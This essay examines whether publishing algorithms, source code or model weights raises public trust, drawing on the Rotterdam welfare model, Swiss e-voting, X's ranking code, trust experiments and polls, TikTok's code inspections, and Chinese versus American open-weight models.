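The journalists had a working copy, so they could invent a welfare recipient, change one fact and see how the score changed. They found that being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch could all raise it. They also scored the people in the training data to see which groups would end up in the highest-ranked tenth. This second test matters because sex, parenthood and income are related in real life, so changing one at a time can produce profiles that few real people have.

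The training data helped explain the bias. The model was trained to detect fraud using data on people Rotterdam had chosen to investigate in the past, who weren't a fair sample of everyone on welfare. Someone with only the source code could have seen that the city used decision trees, but not which people the model singled out.

The city's own auditor warned in 2021 that the model could be biased, and Rotterdam stopped using it that year. The journalists' investigation didn't cause that decision, and it came too late for people who had already been inspected because of their score, but it gave them a much more exact account of how the model had treated people like them.

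### What made scrutiny productive

| System | What outsiders could run | Data | Readers' reward | Pressure on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's "For You" feed | Code and a small trained model | Synthetic | Mostly views and followers | Publicity |
| Community Notes | The full program | Real notes and ratings | Academic papers | Publicity |
| Swiss Post, 2019 | Voting and proof-checking code | Test votes | Prizes and academic papers | Federal approval needed for each vote |
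| Rotterdam | The trained model | Real records of past investigations | Journalism | City auditor |

Being able to run the system seems to have mattered more than how many people read the code. Haines and colleagues fed forged proofs into Swiss Post's own checking program, and it accepted them, so the flaw was hard to dispute. Disputes about X's feed tend to last longer because neither side can run the production model.

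Outsiders need real data to explain some flaws but not others. The Swiss cryptographers didn't need real votes because they were showing that the proofs could fail whatever the votes were. The journalists in Rotterdam needed both the trained model and the data to explain the system's bias, because it came from the city's records.

Rewards affect what people look for. Users who want followers will search X's code for ways to gain views, and they have little reason to check whether it treats political parties equally. In 2021, by contrast, Twitter held a contest with a prize for finding bias in the program that cropped users' photographs, and it supplied a working model and staff to judge the entries. The winner showed that the program favoured slim, young, light-skinned faces, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. Twitter later fired its algorithmic transparency team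 under Musk, as Narayanan noted for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Scrutiny also takes time, and X changes its code often. A researcher who needs three months to test a release may finish after X has replaced it. Swiss Post's system had to stay unchanged long enough for examiners to assess it, and the government could keep it out of the next vote if the examiners found a serious fault. X can ignore a critic or delete the embarrassing lines, as Twitter did with the Musk label.

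Effective scrutiny may lead people to trust a system less, and they may be right to. In March 2019 Swiss voters learned that insiders could forge the proof of an honest count in Swiss Post's voting system. Anyone who had trusted the system because of that proof had good reason to stop. By O'Neill's standard that trust should follow trustworthiness, publishing the code was a success, although it left Swiss Post without its system for four years.

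An owner who publishes code can look less trustworthy than one who doesn't. Many other countries use Scytl's software without publishing the code, and Haines and colleagues couldn't tell whether those systems had the same flaws as the Swiss one. A voter who relied only on news reports would have trusted the secret systems more, simply because nobody had been able to check them.

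## Experiments on whether disclosure raises trust

Polls can't separate the effect of publishing code from the effects of other events around the same time. When Swiss Post released its code in 2019, voters also heard about the flaws, the official warnings and the suspension of the system. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to receive different information and compare the groups, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the information.

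### Access to an algorithm and reasons for its decisions

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, distinguished two meanings of transparency. An algorithm is accessible if outsiders may inspect it, as when its source code is published. It is explainable if the people it affects can get reasons for its decisions, as when a letter tells an applicant that she didn't get a visa because her passport expires too soon.

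He tested access and explanation in two imagined cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Officials usually have little room for judgement in visa cases and a lot in fraud cases. Explanations did more than access to make the decision seem trustworthy. Some of the benefit extended to the human official involved, which suggests that people don't entirely separate their opinion of a system from their opinion of whoever uses it. But the effects differed between the two cases, so he found no general rule that transparency raises trust. He concluded that access alone is not enough to create trust.

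Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in China. Explanations again raised trust, but this time access mattered too, and transparency had a larger effect in the case that involved more judgement. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The finding about explanations is safer to rely on because it appeared in both studies. The different results for access could be due to differences between the countries or to chance.

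By publishing its ranking code, X gives people access to it. X is also testing a tool that shows users the labels on their own posts, which is closer to an explanation. These experiments suggest that the tool would raise trust more than another large code release, although a refused visa is very different from a post that few people see.

Providing an explanation may matter more for trust than what the explanation says. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on algorithms that make recommendations to people using online police services. The second had 1,005 participants and tested explanations that told people exactly what to do to get the result they wanted. All the forms of explanation raised trust, and they affected what people did as well as what they said. The researchers suggest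 that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself. If so, an explanation may raise trust without teaching people much about the algorithm.

People can also understand an algorithm better without trusting it more. In an online experiment on university admissions, 199 people used different displays that explained how an algorithm chose applicants. Interactive displays and displays that showed the algorithm's inner workings improved their understanding. Neither their understanding nor the type of display affected their trust in the algorithm's decisions. This is some evidence against the idea that people distrust algorithms mainly because they can't see inside them.

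### Students who got a lower grade than they expected

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied students on an online course who graded each other's essays and needed the grades for their certificates. An algorithm adjusted each grade to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders.

Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to see one of three versions of their result. The first gave only the final grade. The second added a short explanation of how the algorithm corrected for bias. The third also listed the raw grades from other students and the adjustments. On the same page, the students rated how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. He averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

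The students had also graded their own essays before seeing their results. Kizilcec counted a student as disappointed if the grade they gave themselves was more than two points above the one they received.

| What the student saw | Trust of disappointed students | Trust of other students |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation, raw grades and adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

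Among students who saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others. This gap disappeared among students who also read the explanation, but returned among those who saw the raw grades and adjustments as well. Averaged over all students, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust, so Kizilcec would have found no effect if he had ignored their expectations.

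He thinks people who get the result they expected have little reason to study how it came about. Disappointed people look for a justification, and they may accept a bad result if the procedure seems fair. Seeing the raw grades may have turned disappointed students' attention back to the result. The grades may also have been confusing, since students who saw everything rated their understanding lower than students who saw only the explanation.

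The explanation favored the system by telling students that the procedure corrected for bias. It also mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". Few students would have known what that meant, so some of them may have trusted the system more because it sounded careful.

This experiment is too small to support the claim that too much transparency destroys trust, though people sometimes cite it as evidence. The published statistics imply about 20 disappointed students in the first group and 15 in the third. If the second group had about 17, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from the explanation is roughly −0.1 to 1.5 points, so the true gain could be large or zero. The loss from adding the raw grades is a little more certain, with an interval of about 0.1 to 1.8 points.

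The gap closed partly because the other students trusted the system less when they read the explanation (3.70 instead of 4.18). Kizilcec attributes that drop to chance, and he may be right, but the rise among disappointed students was not much larger. He also couldn't assign disappointment at random. The disappointed students had often overrated their own essays, and people who do that may react differently to explanations.

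The idea that expectations matter is still worth testing elsewhere. Users who think X is hiding their posts are in a similar position to the disappointed students. Many saw X's penalty for reports before the explanation, and misread it.

### Empty and misleading explanations

An explanation that raises trust isn't necessarily a good one. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies of trust in machine learning. Most measured whether people trusted the model, but only three of the 17 that used explanations measured whether people trusted the explanation itself. In a result the review calls worrying, Eiband and colleagues found that placebo explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but gives no useful information, for example "We recommended this meal because our algorithm analysed your preferences."

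An explanation may affect even people who never read it. In experiments by consumer psychologists, people who merely believed they could look up how an algorithm worked felt they understood it better, which could lead them to rely on it without good reason. Published code could have the same effect. Someone who hears that X's code is on GitHub may feel better informed about their feed without opening a file.

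*How do I fool you?* (2019) describes a more serious failure. Its researchers built a model that used race and gender to make decisions, then asked experts in the field whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. The experts were unwilling when they saw the model itself or an explanation that mentioned race and gender, but were very likely to say yes when the explanation left both out. Such an explanation can still match most of a model's decisions, because other facts about a person, such as their postcode, often correlate with race.

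By O'Neill's standard, the honest explanation worked better because it led the experts to reject a model they had good reason to reject. A company that only wanted more trust would have chosen the misleading explanation. To tell whether an explanation is misleading, somebody has to compare it with the system, and they can't do that if the company keeps the system secret. Access can therefore be valuable even if it does little for trust by itself.

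### What people will give up for transparency

People can tell a pollster that transparency matters without giving anything up for it. In a choice experiment, they choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features, and researchers calculate from those choices how much each feature matters to them.

*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* reports two such experiments with more than 3,000 Germans. Participants chose between algorithms for predicting burglaries or skin cancer, or chose to have no algorithm. The algorithms differed in cost, in how far the people affected had a say in the design, and in how many burglaries or cancers they detected. There were three levels of transparency:

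1. Only the software company knew how the algorithm worked.
2. The organisation using it, such as the police, also knew how it worked in general.
3. Independent experts tested it thoroughly.

In the first experiment, participants valued the second level, at which the police understood the algorithm, about as much as an extra 4.5 burglaries predicted out of every 100. According to the researchers' statistical model, people would choose an algorithm that the police understood about twice as often as an otherwise identical one that only its maker understood (e^(0.15 × 4.5) ≈ 2). They would choose an algorithm that predicted 15% of burglaries about four and a half times as often as one that predicted 5% (e^(0.15 × 10) ≈ 4.5).

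The researchers conclude that people will give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness, but whether the gains are small is debatable. Real systems predict only about 5% to 10% of burglaries, so 4.5 points could nearly double the number of correct predictions. When participants chose between algorithms that detected 85% to 95% of cases, they would give up more than six points of effectiveness for some transparency. For skin cancer, that means accepting six more missed cancers in every 100. Effectiveness still influenced their choices more than transparency did.

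Participants didn't value testing by independent experts any more than the police's general knowledge of the system. This is surprising, because Swiss voters were keen to have outside experts inspect internet voting. The wording may explain the result, since the researchers gave people who work for the government as their example of independent experts. Participants had also read that biases could go unnoticed without transparency, which probably made them value transparency more than they otherwise would.

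None of the three levels gave the public access to the code, so the experiments measure how much people value having somebody check an algorithm. A company can arrange such a check without publishing anything.

Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, asked people about algorithms that forecast political events or predict whether offenders will commit new crimes. People trusted these algorithms quite readily compared with other sources of advice, even when they had very little information about them. In a choice experiment, several features that worry scholars mattered little to the public. If people already trust an algorithm they know almost nothing about, disclosure can't raise their trust much and is more likely to help them notice when that trust is a mistake.

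### Choosing a contact-tracing app

In 2020 governments needed millions of people to install apps that warned them if they had been near somebody with Covid-19. Several countries published their apps' source code, partly to reassure people about privacy. Researchers ran choice experiments to find out which kind of app people would install.

Buder, Dieckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Adoption Rates for Contact Tracing App Configurations in Germany*, surveyed 1,472 people about apps with 11 varying features. These are the ones that mattered most, along with two less important ones that concern privacy:

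| Feature | Share of total importance |
|---|---|
| Who runs the app | 21.8% |
| Whether people must use it to move around or return to work | 11.3% |
| How long it keeps data | 10.7% |
| Whether it identifies contacts by name | 10.2% |
| Whether data stays on the phone | 6.0% |
| Whether it records the user's location | 5.9% |

People most wanted an independent research institute to run the app and least wanted an international technology company such as Apple or Google. The team estimated that 69% of people would install the most popular version and 30% the least popular. Both figures are probably too high, because everyone surveyed had heard about the app and thought about it.

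The app's operator was the most important single feature, but four other features covered privacy, and together they accounted for about 33% of the total importance, more than the operator. This helps to reconcile the study with *Preferences in the Intention to Download a COVID Tracing App*, a pilot study of 145 people, mostly students, in the Netherlands and Turkey. The pilot had a single privacy feature (legal data protection or no information about it), which had by far the largest effect. Participants also preferred a government-made app to a company-made one, but less strongly.

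Horvath, Banducci and James (2020), in *Citizens' Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, found that a trusted operator can outweigh a more private design. They asked 1,504 people in Britain to choose between pairs of apps. Some stored data centrally, and others kept most of it on users' phones, which experts considered better for privacy. People chose a central system run by the National Health Service 56% of the time it appeared, compared with 46% for a central system run by the government and 48% for the more private design. Reading a warning about data breaches didn't significantly change people's choices.

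Participants in these three experiments did not learn whether an app's code was public, so the results can't show where openness would rank. Buder and colleagues described the planned German app using documents its developers had posted on GitHub, but didn't include the posting among their 11 features. Naous, Bonner and colleagues, in *Towards Mass Adoption of Contact Tracing Apps*, included transparency in a choice experiment with 300 Germans. Their transparency feature was a screen showing users what data the app had recorded and shared, which is closer to an explanation than to published code.

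Open code could still have affected how many people installed these apps by letting experts check that an app kept data on the phone as promised. People would then have been responding to the experts' verdict on privacy. To measure this, researchers would have to vary whether the code was public separately from whether experts had confirmed the privacy claims. Otherwise, a preference for "open" apps might only reflect an assumption that somebody had checked them.

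### Models and companies that call themselves open

Recent studies of language models contain opinions about openness, but these are not experimental results. *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (2025) reports interviews about ChatGPT in which one participant proposed open-source models as a way to build trust, because users could see how the chatbot works and what data it relies on. Most open-weight models would probably not satisfy this participant, because they come without their training data.

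In *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (2026), people who tried a tool for analysing research interviews that ran on open-source models were more sceptical. Three quarters were concerned about how much data it collected and about privacy during use. They accepted that running a model locally should protect their data, but they couldn't check how developers had built and maintained it. One worried that an open model might contain "malicious code to take user data". The researchers didn't compare them with people using the same tool under a different label, so we can't tell whether the word "open" made them more or less cautious.

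An experiment on genetically modified food comes closer to testing whether describing an organisation as open raises trust in it. Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues (2018), in *Open and transparent research practices and public perceptions*, asked people about organisations that develop the crops. They varied whether the organisation was a university or a company, and whether its description said it followed open research practices, such as announcing a study's methods before running it and sharing the data afterwards. The descriptions that mentioned openness made both kinds of organisation seem more trustworthy, although people trusted universities more overall.

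Participants had only a description of the organisation, so this is evidence that openness works as a signal. The signal is reasonable if the organisation follows these practices, because they make it harder to hide bad results. Landrum and colleagues cite a study of large clinical trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Before researchers had to announce in advance what they would measure, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Publishing some of its ranking code doesn't constrain a company in the same way, but people could trust it just as much if it is also described as "open".

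Another experiment tested trust in X's Community Notes. In *Community notes increase trust in social media fact-checking* (2024), Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs showed 1,810 Americans a mix of misleading and accurate posts. On the misleading posts, some participants saw a short flag attributed to either experts or other users, while others saw a note explaining what was wrong. People on both the left and the right trusted the notes more than the flags, mainly because of the explanation rather than greater trust in ordinary users as fact-checkers. This supports Grimmelikhuijsen's finding about explanations. It leaves open whether publishing the program helps, because participants didn't need to know that X publishes the notes program and its data.

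### Why surveys find a stronger link

Surveys often find that people who consider an organisation transparent also trust it. *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government* (Ripamonti, 2024) reviewed 46 studies of governments, of which 32 took measurements at a single point in time and 13 were experiments. The observational studies, including surveys, often linked transparency to higher trust, but the experiments had more mixed results.

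He attributes part of the difference to common-source bias. Twenty of the studies took both measurements from the same source, usually the same people answering the same questionnaire. An optimistic person may describe the government as both open and trustworthy, and a pessimist may call it neither, even if openness has no effect on trust. Suppose that each answer is the sum of two parts:

rating of transparency = general attitude + unrelated influences

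rating of trust = general attitude + other unrelated influences

Suppose people rate how open an organisation is and how much they trust it, and each rating combines their general attitude toward the organisation with something specific to the question. If these parts vary independently and equally from person to person, the two ratings will have a correlation of 0.5, which many researchers would call strong. In that case, publishing more documents would not raise anybody's trust, because it wouldn't change the general attitude behind both answers. Trust can also raise ratings of openness, when people who already trust an organisation assume that it has nothing to hide.

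*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed university students, who rated ChatGPT on seven qualities, including transparency, and said how much they trusted it overall. Students who considered it more transparent tended to trust it more, and the seven ratings together accounted for 44% of the variation in trust. But the students were all rating the same product, and OpenAI had disclosed the same information to everyone, so the differences in their ratings must have come from their own attitudes, knowledge or use of ChatGPT. The results don't show what would happen if OpenAI published more.

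Experiments avoid this problem because they assign the information at random, so optimists and pessimists end up in every group. But a paragraph of text is a weak substitute for months of news about a company, so an experiment may miss an effect that builds slowly. Participants may also guess that a researcher who mentions openness expects them to approve of it, which would exaggerate the effect.

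The results also depend on whom people learn about and what they learn. Ripamonti notes that showing people how decisions are made raised trust in judges in one study and lowered trust in a local council in another. Disclosure can reveal careful work or a messy argument, and averaging the results of many studies hides this difference.

### Testing a real release

None of these experiments used a real release of code or weights, and none followed people for months to see whether a change in trust lasted. Kizilcec's students had real grades at stake, but they answered the questions on the same page where they first saw their grades. The experiments also didn't test what happens when people hear that a system is open and later learn what experts found in it, as Swiss voters did in 2019.

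X could run such a test with its next release. It could tell a random half of a sample of users that it had published the code. A few months later, it could tell a random half of those users, and a random half of the rest, what outside experts had concluded. It could then ask all four groups how much they trust the feed, and record whether they still use it or switch to a chronological one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation, it would need about 1,600 people on each side of a comparison, a tiny share of X's users. Outside researchers could run a smaller version with paid volunteers, but they would need X's help to see how people's use of the feed changed.

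## Whether trust changed after real releases

No published poll isolates the effect of any of X's code releases on public trust. Pollsters asked Americans about Twitter or X before and after two of the releases, but their questions were broad, and the company was in the news for many other reasons.

### Polls around X's releases

The polling company Morning Consult asked about Twitter daily from December 2021 to 17 April 2023, so its last surveys came just after Twitter published its ranking code on 31 March. The average sample was 35,808 people, with a margin of error of one percentage point. Morning Consult's *Twitter Is Gaining Trust With Republicans, but Losing It With Democrats* (2023) gives the share of each party's supporters who trusted Twitter:

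| | December 2021 | November 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 41% | 27% | 34% |
| Republicans | 25% | 30% | 35% |

Trust rose among supporters of both parties between November and April, but the code was public for less than three weeks of that period. Also in April, Musk removed The New York Times's verification badge, and Twitter labelled NPR, the American public radio network, "state-affiliated media". NPR and several other outlets then stopped using the platform. Morning Consult links the changes in trust to Musk's takeover and his politics, and doesn't mention the code. Daily surveys could show whether trust changed in the first days of April, but the article includes figures for only a few months.

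Musk's purchase of Twitter had already changed public trust in the company a lot before it published its ranking code. *The COVID States Project# 97* compares a survey from October 2022, just before the purchase, with one from the following December and January. Democrats had been 15% more likely than Republicans to trust Twitter to do what is right, but the two parties' levels of trust converged after the purchase. The project surveyed 24,948 people (Shorenstein Center, 2023), so the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

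The polls closest to the January 2026 release are a year apart. For *Trust in Media* (2025), YouGov polled 2,211 American adults on 11 and 12 May 2025. For *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), it polled 2,102 American adults on 25 and 26 May 2026, four months after X published its new system. In 2025, YouGov asked, "How trustworthy is news from the following?" Net trust is the share who called the news trustworthy minus the share who called it untrustworthy.

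| News on | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | +12 | +7 | −5 |
| X | −14 | −21 | −7 |
| Truth Social | −15 | −24 | −9 |
| Snapchat | −21 | −27 | −6 |
| Facebook | −22 | −24 | −2 |
| TikTok | −26 | −32 | −6 |

X lost 7 points, the same as the average for all the social media platforms in the survey. If publishing the code had greatly raised or lowered trust, X would probably have stood out. But given YouGov's margins of error, the change in any one platform's score is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction, so the survey could easily have missed a smaller effect.

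X and Grok were also in the news repeatedly during those twelve months. The "white genocide" replies began two days after the first poll, and the Hitler posts followed in July. In early January 2026, X users were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation into X. Musk promised the new ranking code on 10 January, the day Indonesia announced its block. In a poll taken that month, any reaction to the code would have been very hard to separate from the reaction to the scandal.

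YouGov's question is a poor test because it asks about trust in news on X, not trust in how X ranks posts. A feed could rank posts as the published code describes and still be full of false stories. Someone who learned from the code that X wasn't hiding their posts might trust the ranking more without trusting the news more.

The overall score also hides opposite trends among Democrats and Republicans. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2025* (2025) reports that Democrats' net trust in news on the platform fell from −5 in 2023 to −20 in 2024 and −35 in 2025, while Republicans' trust rose strongly between 2024 and 2025. The 2023 poll ran from 3 to 9 April, the week after Twitter released its code. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2023* (2023) puts net trust in news on Twitter at +14 among adults under 45, but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

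The August 2026 release was the most informative of the three, but nobody appears to have published a comparable poll since. St. Aubin (2026) reports in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* a Pew Research Center finding that about seven in ten Americans think social media companies have too much political power. The question covers the whole industry, so someone who completely trusts X's ranking code could still say yes.

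### Why a poll could miss an effect

Suppose that 10% of people hear about a release, and that the share of them who trust X rises by 10 points. Trust among the whole public then rises by only 1 point (0.10 × 10). Two separate polls of 1,000 people have a margin of error of about 4.4 points on the difference between them:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1 point, a pollster would need about 39,000 people in each poll. Even Morning Consult's very large survey is too small to detect such a change reliably, because a margin of error of 1 point on each reading gives a margin of about 1.4 points on the difference between two readings.

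A pollster could ask people whether they had heard about the release and look only at those who had. Detecting a 10-point change among them would take about 390 such people in each poll. If one person in ten has heard, that means interviewing about 3,900 people, a tenth of the earlier number. Because nobody can tell in advance who will hear about a release, the pollster would have to interview the same 3,900 people before and after it, then compare those who heard with those who didn't.

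That comparison would remove most of the effect of widely known scandals. It wouldn't be perfect, because people who notice a code release probably also follow other news about X more closely. Some will be programmers, and some will be admirers of Musk who already trusted the company.

Pollsters could also ask people for their reasons, which they seldom do. Business Insider reported on a survey in which 44% of respondents distrusted X, but the pollsters hadn't asked why. The article could only list possible causes, such as Musk cutting the trust and safety team from about 230 people to about 20.

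X's releases are unlikely to have had a very large effect on the general public, at least for January 2026, because X's score moved with everyone else's. The missing evidence doesn't show that they had no effect.

### TikTok's offer to reviewers

TikTok offered a few chosen reviewers much deeper access than X has given the public. In July 2020 its chief executive, Kevin Mayer, said outside experts would be able to examine the code behind its recommendations at a new centre in Los Angeles. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to collect data on Americans or to influence what they saw.

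In 2022 TikTok proposed a much stricter arrangement to the US government. Oracle, an American software company, would store Americans' data, inspect the source code, compile the app itself and send it to the app stores. The reviewers would then have known that the app people installed came from the code they had read, an assurance that X hasn't provided. The government would also have had the power to shut TikTok down in the United States if the company broke the agreement. TikTok opened a second centre, in Maryland, where Oracle's engineers could read the code.

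Congress still required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. In December 2022 ByteDance had admitted that employees looked at the data of American journalists while trying to find out who was leaking information to them. The House passed a bill in March 2024 by 352 to 65, and President Biden signed a version of it into law in April. ByteDance had until 19 January 2025 to complete the sale, or app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving TikTok.

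When TikTok challenged the law, the government told the court why inspecting the source code wasn't enough. Oracle had estimated that reviewing TikTok's code, about 2 billion lines, would take three years. ByteDance's engineers in China would keep changing the code during the review.

The government's other objections would have applied even to a short program that never changed. Some data about Americans would still have gone to ByteDance under the proposed agreement. Officials didn't trust ByteDance to keep its promises and feared they wouldn't notice if it broke them. Source code can't show whether a government will give the code's owner a secret order next year. TikTok offered inspection as a substitute for trust, but the arrangement still required some trust in ByteDance.

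TikTok reasonably replied that the government had admitted having no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. But lawmakers were acting on what ByteDance could be forced to do, which clean code could not disprove. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, relying on the danger to Americans' data.

The sale went through a year later, in January 2026, and a new company, in which ByteDance kept just under 20%, took over the security of TikTok's American data and recommendations. Oracle remained responsible for checking security, but the new company had owners whom the American government accepted.

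Neither the inspections nor the sale seems to have made the public trust TikTok. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Distrust of tech companies*, based on a poll taken some time after July 2022, reports that 59% of respondents distrusted TikTok to collect and use their data, compared with 52% for Facebook and 50% for Twitter. TikTok also had the lowest net trust of any social media platform in YouGov's polls of 2023, 2025 and 2026. Between the 2025 and 2026 polls, TikTok was sold and its score fell from −26 to −32. That was close to the average fall, so the sale probably didn't cause it.

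### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

When a company publishes a language model's weights, anybody can run a copy on their own computers. This separates the model from its developer, much as Washington wanted to separate TikTok from its Chinese owner, but without a sale. DeepSeek is a useful test because people could choose between its app, which sends their conversations to China, and the same weights on somebody else's servers.

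DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, so many people were willing to try a chatbot run from China, but several governments restricted it. On 30 January Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices on 4 February, and Taiwan, several South Korean ministries and the states of Texas and New York imposed similar bans within weeks.

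American companies were already offering R1 themselves. Microsoft added it to its cloud service on 29 January and Amazon did so the next day. Customers of these services could use the model without sending anything to DeepSeek.

Microsoft trusted the weights of DeepSeek's R1 after working on them itself, but it didn't trust DeepSeek's app. In May 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that Microsoft didn't let its employees use the app because of the risk that data would go to China and that Chinese propaganda would influence the answers. Microsoft was still selling access to R1, and Smith said it had been able to modify the model to remove harmful behaviour.

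Many users seem to make the same distinction. Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* describes a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 users worldwide by the consultancy Artificial Analysis. It found that 71% of respondents in the United States and 87% in the European Union were willing to use Chinese language models. More than half in each place said they would only use a model hosted outside China. Whether that means more than half of all respondents or of the willing ones, most of the willing Americans made the location of the servers a condition.

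This survey may be biased. Artificial Analysis sells information about AI models, so it benefits when customers have many models to choose from. The respondents already use AI, so they are probably more open to a new model than the general public. Neither bias would easily explain why so many respondents objected to Chinese servers but accepted Chinese models.

Publishing the weights therefore moved some trust from the maker to the host. A customer who uses R1 through Microsoft relies on Microsoft to keep their conversations private and the service running. If DeepSeek changes its own service, the customer's copy stays the same.

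But DeepSeek's training still determines what the model knows, which subjects it avoids and how easily a malicious instruction can divert it, unless the host finds the problem and retrains the model. The tests of R1 found censorship and weak security in the weights themselves, so moving them to a server in Virginia doesn't fix either problem. Customers also have to trust that the host has looked for such problems, and Smith gave the senators no details that would let an outsider check Microsoft's changes.

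The end user may not know that there is a choice to make. Airbnb's customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, described in October 2025 as good, fast and cheap. A guest who asks that agent for a refund is relying on Airbnb and has probably never thought about Alibaba.

### Whether the country of origin still matters

If open weights let buyers check everything they cared about, a model's country of origin would stop mattering once it ran on a trusted server. Developers' behaviour gives this idea some support. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* summarises a Stanford analysis that found Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. Of the new models that developers made by retraining an existing one, 63% started from a Chinese model. Singapore's national AI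 project, a government programme, also builds on Qwen.

Downloads are a rough measure of reliance. One company may download the same model hundreds of times for its servers, and a hobbyist may retrain one for fun without ever using it for anything important. But developers could have picked American open-weight models instead, so by O'Neill's standard their choices are better evidence of trust than the continued use of X by people who can't easily leave it.

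Price may explain much of American developers' switch to Chinese models. Sai Molige, a manager at the security company Forescout, told ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* that these models cost 60% to 90% less to run, and he thinks this gap, "not parity on trust or security", is why developers are switching. Forescout sells protection against security risks, so it has an interest in describing the models as less secure, but Molige's explanation fits that of Chesky, who had no such interest. In the same article, Oliver Simonnet of CultureAI, another security company, points to control over where the model runs and where the data stays.

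*Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by August 2026 more large companies were warming to Chinese open-weight models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in July the Trump administration was considering security warnings and limits on government purchases, which would discourage companies from using the models without banning them. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported restrictions on what public bodies could buy, but still no blanket ban.

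A later proposal would use disclosure to reduce reliance on Chinese models. In November, three people told Reuters that the Trump administration was considering making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use these models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a repost of the Reuters story, describes this as a "name and shame" campaign and says it wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support. The plan would work only if customers objected to companies using Chinese models. It would apply even though the weights are public and even if Airbnb ran the models in America, so its supporters must think that a Chinese name puts people off regardless.

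Amazon made a similar bet on 1 December, when it released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion weights. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) reports that Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud business, said the market lacked a capable open-weight model from "a trusted, U.S. based organization". Nvidia, Meta and the start-ups Arcee AI and Reflection also offer American open-weight models, so Wood's point was probably as much about capability as about trust.

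Amazon (2026) writes in its announcement that customers value open weights because they can keep a model on their own machines and retrain it with their own data. Customers would have the same control over a Chinese model, so if control were all they needed, Amazon would gain nothing by mentioning a model's nationality.

Buyers have sensible reasons to care who made an open model. They can't read the weights of Ergo or Kimi, and no general test can rule out a hidden backdoor in either. But an American buyer can sue Amazon in an American court, and Amazon would lose a lot of other business if somebody found that it had planted a backdoor. These are reasons to trust the maker, whether or not it publishes the weights.

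Ergo's sales may give some idea of how much buyers value this trust. By Amazon's own figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on some public coding tests, by 63.3 to 46.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 77.9 to 74.2 on DeepSWE. Ergo wins on Amazon's private software engineering test, by 65.4 to 58.6, and costs slightly less there, at $1.41 a task against $1.58. A buyer who believes the public tests and still chooses Ergo may be accepting weaker performance because of the model's origin. They may also just want the faster model, or already keep all their data with Amazon. Fried notes that Amazon can give Ergo away and still earn money by running it.

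## When disclosure is called transparency theatre

Critics call a disclosure transparency theatre when it makes a company look open without letting outsiders check what matters. The phrase echoes "security theatre", security expert Bruce Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. In spring 2023, *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, a commentary from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, applied the phrase to Twitter's release of its ranking code.

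Critics use "transparency theatre" for three different complaints. One is that a company left out the parts people need to answer their question, as X did in January 2026 when it published a formula without the coefficients.

Disclosure is also called transparency theatre when a company publishes one thing while closing off something that outsiders found more useful. To judge this, somebody has to compare everything outsiders could examine before and after the release, not just look at the new files.

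Critics also object when a company's disclosure looks complete but nobody can match it to the system in use. Huawei's British reviewers could read the source code, but for years they could not match it to the systems in use.

Some critics also accuse the company of bad faith. Robison reports that Anil Dash, then chief executive of the software company Glitch, called Twitter's 2023 release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". He compared it to misinformation, which builds a false story around something true. Outsiders can rarely prove a motive, and users don't need to prove one to find out whether X is hiding their posts. The three complaints can all be true even if the company meant well.

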